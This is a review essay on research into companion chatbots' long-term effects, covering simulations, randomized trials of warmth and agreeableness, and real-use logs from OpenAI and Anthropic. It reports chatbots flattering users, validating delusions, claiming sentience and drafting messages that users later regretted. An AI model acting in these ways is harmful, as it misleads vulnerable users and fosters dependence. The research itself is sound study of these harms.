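Most simulations consist of one continuous conversation. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead simulated children, teenagers and young adults using a companion chatbot for thirty days, with up to seven turns a day. After each day, a model condensed the conversation into notes, and the chatbot received the three most relevant notes the next day. The researchers ran 432 trials with six chatbots and scored each day's safety from 0 to 4.

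Shen and colleagues mainly measure the share of trials in which the average score so far is at least as high as the score on day 1. By day 30, this share had fallen to between 37.5 percent for MiniMax-M2.5 and 55.6 percent for GPT-4o, with nearly all of the fall in the first 20 days. They conclude that short tests overestimate safety and that simulations should last about 20 days or longer.

But this measure would fall even if the chatbot never changed. Suppose a chatbot scores 3 or 4 each day with equal probability. On day 1, the share is 100 percent by definition. A trial that starts with a 3 can never average less than 3, while the average of one that starts with a 4 falls below 4 the first time it gets a 3. So the share would be 75 percent on day 2, 62.5 percent on day 3, and close to 50 percent from about day 7. The six real chatbots averaged 47 percent on day 30, which is weak evidence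 of any decline. The average score on each day would be a better test.

### Forecasting a failure

If conversations go wrong gradually, a system might predict the failure from the early turns. In *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this using only the text of the conversation. After each turn, the model estimates how likely the first safety violation is to come one turn later, two turns later, and so on, or not at all within the period it covers. It predicted 88.3 percent of later failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 12.3 percent.

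How useful the system is depends on how common failures are. Half of the 10,000 conversations in the dataset were harmful. Suppose that only 1 in 100 conversations will end in failure, and that the system flags 12.3 percent of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 conversations, it would correctly flag about 88 and wrongly flag about 1,218, or roughly 14 false alarms for every correct flag. That might be acceptable if a flag only made the next reply more cautious, but not if it led to a call to the user's family.

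The harmful conversations in the dataset were also attempts to misuse a model, and in each one the violation occurred at an identifiable turn. A forecaster for emotional dependence would need examples labeled with the moment dependence began, which nobody has. It would also have to warn weeks ahead, whereas two or three turns may take only a few minutes. Picano and Niyato's planner also looks ahead, but it avoids the need for labels only by assuming how users move from one stage to the next.

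### Declining replies and harmed people

Simulation lets researchers control exactly what each model receives. They can send every model the same messages, or change the length of the history while keeping the last message the same, without hurting anyone. They can also repeat a test cheaply when a new model comes out, which matters because developers have already replaced many of the models in these studies.

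The simulated user cannot become lonely or lose a skill. In the attachment test, Singh and colleagues instructed the model playing the user to have no realizations and to keep escalating even if the chatbot objected, so a chatbot that would have persuaded a real person to call a friend gets no credit for it. Shen and colleagues let their simulated users change. They represent traits such as separation anxiety as numbers between 0 and 1, and another model reads each day's conversation and adjusts the numbers by up to 0.2. An increase in a simulated child's attachment therefore reflects that second model's prediction of how children react.

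Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, measured how the simulated user's language changed. They had a model imitate Reddit users, based on five of each user's past posts, and talk to three chatbots for 34 turns. A classifier then estimated how much the simulated user's language resembled posts from forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations. The scores rose over the conversation for imitations of people who had often posted in such forums, but stayed level or fell for the others. Both speakers were language models, and the researchers make no clinical claim. *SimAI* (2026), which also simulates vulnerable users, likewise presents its results as evidence about how models behave and leaves open whether they carry over to real conversations.

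A chatbot's answers can get worse without harming a user who ignores them. A user can also be harmed while the answers stay good. Ben, the lonely user in the earlier example, may get a hundredth comforting reply that is as good as the first while he loses touch with his friends. A test that measures only whether replies get worse would miss this harm. It would also miss the harm to a student who can no longer program without an assistant that has written their code perfectly for a year.

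## Randomized trials of chatbot use

Researchers have also tested chatbots on users in randomized trials, which assign people to treatments by chance. Some of the results seem to conflict because the trials varied different things, including how warm the assistant was, what people discussed with it and whether they used it at all.

### Setting the strength of warmth

Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector to vary how strongly an assistant seeks a relationship with its user. They chose this over written instructions such as "be warm", which give only coarse control and which a user can undo by asking for a different style.

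A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + λ × *v*

Here *v* is the steering vector and λ (lambda) sets its strength. To find *v*, Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. They then trained *v* so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made that reply less likely. A positive λ makes the assistant warmer, a negative λ makes it more distant, and zero leaves it unchanged. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model.

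The steering mostly held when simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation. The steered model's warmth changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models that followed written instructions changed by about 4 points. The steering vector also raised the model's score on a sycophancy test, from 36.9 percent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 percent at λ = 1.5. People with a warmer assistant probably had a more flattering one too, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

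In the main trial, 1,996 British adults had at least one conversation with their version of the assistant. Participants were scheduled to talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, a total of 20 conversations. Everyone had the same schedule, so the trial varied the warmth of the replies rather than the hours of use. Random assignment also determined whether participants discussed emotional matters or British policy, and whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about five weeks later.

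### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (feeling driven to have it again). A person can have one without the other, as when a smoker craves cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every conversation by asking participants to rate from 0 to 100 how likeable and how engaging the assistant was. They measured wanting once a week by asking how much participants agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

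Participants liked the warm versions more at first, but this advantage shrank over the month, partly because people with distant versions came to like theirs more. Sadness at the end of the week grew among people with warm versions. By the end, people with a positive λ rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale than people with a negative λ did (95 percent interval 3.2 to 8.5).

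A single session had no detectable effect of this kind a month later (1.3 points). People in the main trial, however, answered the question just after their last conversation. The difference between the two studies could therefore mean that the effect builds up with repetition, or that the effect of one session fades within a month.

Another measure avoids this problem. At the end of each study, participants could leave immediately or stay without extra pay to say goodbye to the assistant. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session (odds ratio 2.02, interval 1.74 to 2.33), and the assistant's warmth affected the choice only after a month. Participants were not randomly assigned between the studies, so the comparison is not proof. Still, it is the closest any of these trials comes to showing that a style of reply with no measurable effect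 in one session can have an effect when repeated.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at individual participants and found that wanting rose while liking fell for 23 percent of them, a pattern they treat as an early signal of dependency. They estimate that one extra person develops this pattern for every 23 who use a warm assistant instead of a distant one. The estimate is one for every 11 when a warm assistant that discusses emotional matters is compared with a distant one that discusses policy. However, the main classification depends only on the direction of change, so it would include someone whose sadness rose from 10 to 12 while their liking fell from 70 to 69.

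None of this was accompanied by worse health on average. Before and after the month, participants completed questionnaires on loneliness, social ties, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. They measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people typically vary. Users of warm and distant assistants differed by 0.00 SD on emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 SD on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects of warmth.

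The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (−0.06 SD, interval −0.11 to −0.01). Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed policy had improved, and those who discussed emotional matters had hardly changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from benefiting without directly harming them.

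### Why less is not always safer

Liking, attachment, seeing the assistant as a friend, and wanting AI companionship in the future all peaked at λ = 0.5. They were lower at λ = 1, possibly because people found so much emotion from a machine off-putting.

When attachment rises and then falls as warmth increases, less warmth isn't always safer. Suppose average attachment is 40 at λ = 0, 50 at λ = 0.5 and 44 at λ = 1. A developer who reduces an assistant's warmth from 1 to 0.5 would increase attachment by 6 points. A cap at 0.5 would still permit the setting with the most attachment. Users also like that setting best, so a developer who wants to please them has a reason to choose it. A cap works only if it is well below the peak, and testing five settings shows only roughly where the peak is.

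Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and placed the most recent ones at about λ = 0.3 on average. At that point on the curve, reducing warmth would reduce attachment. Models released since then may fall elsewhere on the curve.

The best setting also depends on the outcome. Participants' belief that AI is conscious rose steadily with λ, so turning the warmth down from 1 to 0.5 would weaken that belief while strengthening attachment. With a very distant assistant (λ = −1), 15.8 percent of participants who said goodbye felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent at the other settings.

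A per-response policy could in principle handle such a curve by forbidding only moderately warm replies, but no reviewer would accept a rule that fails a moderately friendly reply and passes a gushing one. OpenAI's examples of forbidden companionship are mostly gushing, such as an assistant that claims to see the user in a way their friends never could. Rules based on such examples may remove the replies that put people off and leave the moderately warm ones that make people attached.

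### Agreement and memory

Kirk and colleagues varied warmth and flattery together, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues kept the tone constant and varied only how the assistant responded to the user's views. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial included an agreeable assistant, a neutral one, and one that challenged participants. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

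Compared with the neutral assistant, the agreeable one had no detectable effect on how well participants felt other people understood them (−0.08 SD) or on their willingness to admit they might be wrong (0.01 SD). Participants generally preferred to ask someone close to them for advice, but the agreeable assistant weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD). This effect appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

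The difference in social satisfaction described earlier was 0.20 SD. Satisfaction was lower among participants who felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people they knew. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being understood without effort raises the standard by which people judge their friends. That is plausible, but the trial did not randomize how well understood people felt, so something else could explain the association.

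Users may not protect themselves from this. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three assistants without labels, and 54.6 percent said the agreeable one was the assistant they most wanted to keep using. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best, and were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

Memory could strengthen these effects, since an assistant that knows the user can be more convincing. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some assistants had summaries of the earlier conversations, some had a profile from a questionnaire, and others had neither. Changes in how close, competent and useful the assistant seemed depended more on repeated exposure than on personalization. But everyone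 had the same number of conversations, so answering the same questions every day could also have caused some of the change. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made the assistant seem slightly more like a friend but had no effect on emotional or social health.

### Changing whether people use AI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. The trial randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. In the revised analysis, none of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use. Because every participant used an assistant, the trial can compare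 these conditions but can't show whether using an assistant is good or bad for people.

People who used the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes. But participants chose how much to use it, so this part of the study is observational, and existing loneliness may explain both the heavier use and the worse outcomes.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with friends and family. Chatbot users reported a growing desire to connect with other people over the first two weeks.

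Participants who attributed more human qualities to the chatbot said it had more influence on their relationships, but the researchers did not randomize that perception either. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, at a follow-up four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

A much larger French trial had a less reassuring result. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) compares people who held a personal conversation with an AI tool every day for 28 days with people who carried on as usual. Fortune (2026) reports 12,365 participants, half of them in the conversation group. Fréget and colleagues found that the daily conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings and reduced life satisfaction. People in the conversation group also ate more dinners alone,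 although Fortune reports that they found the conversations pleasant. As in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's enjoyment of the conversations was a poor guide to whether they benefited.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of removing access to AI instead. Between May and July 2026, 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

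Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (*p* = 0.028, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 if the test was two-sided). The 14-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). Their mood, general wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly.

These participants used AI mainly for productivity, not as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4 percent of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of the topics in their conversations. Some said that without AI they asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. An exploratory analysis of possible causes linked part of the reduction in loneliness to more time with people (−0.025 SD, interval −0.057 to −0.001) and more satisfying contact (−0.054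 SD, interval −0.104 to −0.010).

If Zhao and colleagues are right, a good recipe from a chatbot can contribute to loneliness by removing a reason to call one's mother. A per-response policy against flirting or disparaging friends would not prevent this, because the recipe itself is fine. This is the clearest case in any of these trials of a possible harm from replies that a reviewer should pass.

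### Why the results differ

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* describes a trial in which 296 students starting university spent two weeks interacting with a supportive chatbot or another student, or writing a short journal entry each day. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot reduced negative mood, but only the students who texted another student became less lonely. They were also the most likely to keep up the habit afterwards.

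The table puts this result beside the others.

| Trial | Length | What it compared | Loneliness or social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warm and distant assistants | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text and voice; types of conversation | No significant difference |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Agreeable and neutral assistants | Slightly less satisfaction, same time with others |
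| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Companion chatbot and word games | No significant difference |
| *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* | 2 weeks | Chatbot, fellow student and journal | Less loneliness only with a fellow student |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Daily personal conversations and usual habits | More loneliness, more dinners alone |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | 14 days and 1 day without AI | Less loneliness, more contact |

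Much of the disagreement comes from what each trial compared. If using any assistant replaces time with friends, people given warm and distant assistants lose the same amount of that time, so comparing the two groups won't detect the effect of that loss. The French and American trials changed whether people used AI at all, one by having people start and the other by having them stop, and both linked more use to more loneliness.

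Sample size explains some of the remaining difference between the results. With 183 people in two equal groups, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.41 SD. With 12,365 people, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.05 SD if nobody drops out. Guingrich and Graziano would therefore usually have missed an effect the size of the one Zhao and colleagues found. Their result is good evidence against a large effect on typical users over three weeks, but not much evidence either way about a small one.

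The populations and uses differed too. The French participants were told to talk about personal matters, while the Americans were regular users who had mostly used chatbots for work. We can't determine from the *p*-values whether the two groups became lonelier for the same reason. Someone who has to confide in a chatbot every day might start to notice how few people they confide in. That could increase reported loneliness, though it wouldn't explain the dinners eaten alone.

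The timing of measurement also matters. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports experiments in which companion apps relieved loneliness in the short term. A person can feel better after each conversation and still be lonelier at the end of a month if the conversations replace something that would have helped more.

A purpose-built product may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial in which American students used Flourish, an app whose AI coach leads them into short wellbeing exercises. The trial included 486 undergraduates, some with the app and some on a waiting list, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025). The students with the app reported better wellbeing. Because the app is designed around such exercises, the trial can't show that a general chatbot has the same effect, but it is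 evidence against the claim that regular conversation with AI always makes people worse off.

### From a month to a year

Zhao and colleagues measured a two-week effect on loneliness of 0.1 SD. Multiplying this by 26 is not a reliable way to estimate the effect over a year, and would give an implausibly large change of 2.6 SD. The effect could equally stay at 0.1 SD or disappear as people adjust.

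The trials already show effects that develop at different speeds. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people formed a view of the assistant as a tool or a friend within a week and then largely kept it, while sadness at the end of the week kept growing. Participants in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues changed their preferences for advice early, but felt better understood by the agreeable assistant as the weeks passed. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the gap in daily social contact between the two groups widened throughout the two weeks. Feelings of competence and autonomy differed only at the follow-up, two weeks after people could use AI again. In a four-week trial, researchers could miss a slow effect like this or mistake a temporary reaction for a lasting one.

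Quitting also reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while the number of minutes they usually spent on AI each day made no difference. Years of use may weaken people's habit of asking one another for help. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways, because account age was not randomly assigned. The result is another reason to doubt a safety limit that counts only minutes per day, and it suggests that trials with new users could underestimate the effect on long-term users.

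One short conversation seems to have little long-term effect. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British participants to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Discussing a problem lowered wellbeing compared with discussing hobbies, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later.

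Studies that follow chatbot users for a year have so far had to be observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 (37.1 percent) answered again about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. PsyPost describes a 12-month survey by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn in which 979 of 2,149 participants completed all four rounds. Keeping people in a year-long trial would be at least as hard, and researchers would also have to persuade one group to avoid AI for the whole year.

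### Dropouts, self-reports and the vulnerable few

Even the short trials lost participants, and sometimes more from one group than the other. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 85.9 percent of the 14-day group completed the final survey of the main study, compared with 74.3 percent of the one-day group. Pay may help explain the difference, since successful abstainers earned a bonus of $80 for 14 days and $5.71 for one day.

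If the one-day group had also kept 85.9 percent of its members, it would have had about 37 more people at the end, or 13.5 percent of the larger total. Those 37 people's loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.7 SD more than that of the others in their group to cancel the 0.10 SD difference. That is possible but unlikely, and the researchers' own adjustment for dropouts gave similar results.

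Self-reports are a bigger weakness, because people who know they have given up AI may expect to feel better. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group said they were using AI considerably less than the one-day group (−0.43 SD). But in the ChatGPT records that 326 people chose to share, the groups did not differ significantly in messages or time. Participants may have used other AI services less, or those who shared records may not have been typical. Participants may also have reported the change they thought they should have made, and could have done the same when asked about loneliness.

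Luettgau and colleagues had a similar problem measuring whether people followed advice. Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent later said they had followed the assistant's advice. So did 59.5 percent of those who had only talked about hobbies, which suggests that much of the 75.6 percent reflects low-stakes advice or people overstating how much they followed it. Behavior is harder to exaggerate, so even crude behavioral measures such as the unpaid goodbye are valuable.

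An average also doesn't show how much responses vary between people. An average reduction in loneliness of 0.1 SD could mean a slight change for everyone, or a change of 1 SD for one person in ten and none for the rest. When Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group about their social lives during the trial, 41.5 percent of the answers described an improvement, 42.3 percent little or no change, and 8.8 percent a worse or mixed experience.

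Researchers can look for groups that respond more strongly, but they have to guess which characteristics matter. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that agreeable AI had larger effects on people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. However, Ibrahim and colleagues did not select people in crisis, and Luettgau and colleagues deliberately avoided the intensive and crisis use that has caused the most concern.

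Even samples this large can miss rare disasters. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues could press a button to report harm, and the only reports concerned technical faults. If none of the 1,996 people had a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15 percent (3 divided by 1,996, a standard approximation for the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). A rate that high would mean about 150,000 severe reactions among 100 million similar users.

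## What records of real use show

Chatbot companies hold logs from hundreds of millions of people, enough to reveal problems too rare for a trial to detect. Some users who say a chatbot harmed them have given their conversations to researchers. Both kinds of record come from ordinary use, whereas people in a trial are often paid to chat on a schedule.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of three problems in a given week. It also reports test results for an October update to GPT-5, then the default model. The figures are based on what OpenAI calls taxonomies, guides that describe signs of trouble in a conversation and good and bad ways for the model to respond. The taxonomy for emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as exclusive attachment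 to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Compliant replies in difficult test conversations, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Compliant replies in the same tests, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
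| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applies these rates to more than 800 million weekly users and estimates that about 1.2 million people a week showed heightened attachment to ChatGPT and about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

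Someone who looked only at messages would find heightened attachment at a fifth of the rate among users. The two rates are related by a simple formula:

share of messages flagged = share of users flagged × *r* × *s*

Here *r* is how many messages a flagged user sends compared with the average user, and *s* is the share of that user's messages that show the problem. For emotional reliance, 0.03 percent equals 0.15 percent times *r* times *s*, so *r* × *s* is 0.2. If attached users write as much as everyone else, one in five of their messages shows the attachment. If they write ten times as much, only one in fifty does, so a reviewer who picked one of their messages at random would see no sign of attachment 98 percent of the time.

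The same calculation doesn't work for suicide because OpenAI defined the two figures differently. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

A weekly rate also doesn't show how long a problem lasts. The published 0.15 percent could come from the same people showing heightened attachment every week or from different people each week. In a stable user base, the first pattern would affect 0.15 percent of users over a year, and the second would affect 7.8 percent (52 × 0.15). Only the first pattern, a small group with a lasting problem, looks much like dependence, since the second would mean a large group going through a brief phase.

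OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. Because these problems are so rare, a small change in what counts as a sign of one can greatly change the estimates.

### What a compliance score grades

The 97 percent score for emotional reliance means that an automated grader found 97 percent of the updated model's replies acceptable in a set of more than 1,000 conversations. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to draw out bad replies. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the grader checks that the model produces nothing the company's policies on unhealthy dependence disallow. (A system card is the safety document that accompanies a model.)

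In one example of a good reply, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is meant to add to what they get from other people, not replace it, and asks what makes these chats feel easier. A grader can confirm that the reply encourages human contact but can't know whether the user called anyone afterwards, so the score would be the same even if every user in the test had become more isolated.

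Of the three measures, the automated score shows the largest improvement. By that score, non-compliant replies about emotional reliance fell from 50 to 3 percent, a reduction of 94 percent. OpenAI estimated a reduction of about 80 percent in real use, and clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 42 percent fewer undesired replies. These results don't contradict one another, because the conversations and baselines differ.

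The clinicians also agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50 percent of the time. Compliance with a written taxonomy can exceed 90 percent even when experts disagree this often, because the grader applies one set of answers to the questions the experts disagree on.

OpenAI also built a set of difficult long conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide, and estimates that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable in them. This is evidence that a safeguard still works late in a conversation, where safeguards were known to be weaker, but it doesn't show how the long conversation affects the user.

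### Newer scores

About two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compared test results with measurements from real traffic. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional-reliance test but better in real use, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the real-use improvement. The test conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from earlier models, so a model can do worse on them and still do better with ordinary users.

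OpenAI's real-use measurements came from A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users. OpenAI counted undesired replies in each group but reported nothing about how the users were doing.

By 2026, OpenAI's tests included simulated users who react to what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the share of replies in these conversations that broke no policy. The model scored 0.999 for mental health, 0.963 for emotional reliance and 0.913 for self-harm. Its predecessor had scored 0.995 for emotional reliance, and OpenAI says the decline was not statistically significant.

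An average over replies also hides how many conversations contained a violation, which matters because users experience whole conversations. If violations were independent and a conversation had 20 replies, a rate of 0.995 would mean that about 10 percent of conversations contained at least one violation, while 0.963 would mean 53 percent. Violations probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real shares are likely to be lower.

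Another method uses real conversations. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took recent conversations with an older model, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply, and estimated how often the new reply would break a rule. The estimate for harassment was about 0.056 percent of turns. This is a good way to predict the rate of bad replies before release, but it can't predict changes in users, because each conversation ends with the rewritten reply.

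OpenAI has made more progress on recognizing danger from context. When it introduced safety summaries in May 2026, it reported that safe responses across several conversations improved by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and 52 percent in cases of harm to others, but it gave no starting rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on tests in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends, but these tests also concern self-harm and violence. The card reports an improvement in how the model answers teenagers in cases of emotional reliance.

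### Following heavy users for three months

OpenAI has followed individual users in at least one published study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The study was part of a project with the MIT Media Lab that also included the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. To analyze the logs, the researchers ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations, and no person read the conversations.

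The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day, the researchers added the 1,000 users with the most voice messages to a group of "power users" and kept them in it for the rest of the study. A random sample of voice users served as the control group. A language model checked the transcripts for 25 emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. It flagged every cue more often for power users than for control users, and some cues more than twice as often.

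Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 power users, who spoke mostly English, and found that emotional use was very uneven. For most cues, the typical user triggered the classifier in less than 1 percent of conversations, if ever. Regular emotional use appeared only in the top tenth, and for a few people a cue appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this group almost entirely.

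To see how people changed, the researchers calculated the daily share of each user's conversations that contained a given cue and fitted a straight line to those shares. They did this for users with at least 14 days of activity, roughly half of the heavy group. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a few users showed more emotional cues as the weeks passed.

This is the best evidence in any of the logs against the idea that heavy use generally deepens attachment. It has gaps, though. The slope measures the share of conversations with a cue, not the number, so someone who went from two emotional conversations a day to ten would have a flat line if their other conversations also increased fivefold. People also entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use. If that day was also unusually emotional, a return to normal would look like a decline. The study began in late 2024, before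 ChatGPT drew on past chats automatically.

Emotional cues increased for a few users, but Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model or something else in those users' lives was responsible. A divorce, for example, could cause the same increase as a manipulative chatbot.

The researchers did connect some logs with users' descriptions of themselves. Of 4,076 users who answered a short survey, about 400 also had enough English conversations to analyze. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of loneliness, dependence and affection in their chats. The classifiers therefore detect something that users recognize, at least among people willing to fill in a survey.

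### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a different harm, disempowerment, in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered when their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. An assistant could contribute to this by agreeing that a user's colleagues are conspiring against them, calling a user's partner "toxic", or writing every message a user sends to a romantic interest.

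Because researchers can rarely tell someone's true values from a transcript, the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user.

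The rate of 0.076 percent and OpenAI's 0.07 percent for psychosis or mania measure different things, although the figures are close. OpenAI counted users who showed symptoms in a given week, regardless of how well the model answered. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, whether or not the user was ill.

About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development. Programming made up about 40 percent of use, so the overall rate depends mostly on how much of the product's use is programming.

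The study also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 percent, users had taken an action they regretted, typically sending a message that Claude had drafted. These rates are probably too low, since most people who regret a message have no reason to return and tell the chatbot. The rates also depend on users' own accounts and on how a classifier labeled them.

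Most patterns of distorted belief escalated during the conversation. The user asked for validation, Claude gave it, and the user built further claims on the answer. Distorted value judgments usually stayed at the same level, with the user asking for one verdict after another. A rule based on escalation would therefore catch distorted beliefs better than distorted value judgments.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did conversations in which a user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average in conversations with evidence that users had made value judgments or taken actions at odds with their own values, often with signs of regret. A company that trained its model on such ratings could reward replies that mislead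 people, because someone with a false belief usually doesn't know it is false.

The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase, because the share also rose within those topics. Sharma and colleagues can't tell how much of the rest came from new models, from different people leaving ratings, or from users growing more willing to confide in Claude.

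Their work is less informative about dependence. The classifier rates reliance as severe when a user apparently can't function without the AI, and in about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. But the study judged each conversation separately instead of following users over time, so it could record that someone had nobody else to talk to, but not whether they'd had friends before they started using Claude. The study also doesn't treat loss of skill as disempowering in itself. A student who forgot how to program would count only if the lost skill affected their grasp of reality or their ability to act on their values.

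### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

The best source on single users over months is a collection of transcripts from people who say a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 of these people. Some users answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization. A language model labeled each message using 28 codes, including codes for users expressing delusions and chatbots claiming to be sentient. In a sample of labels, the model matched the majority of human raters 77.9 percent of the time.

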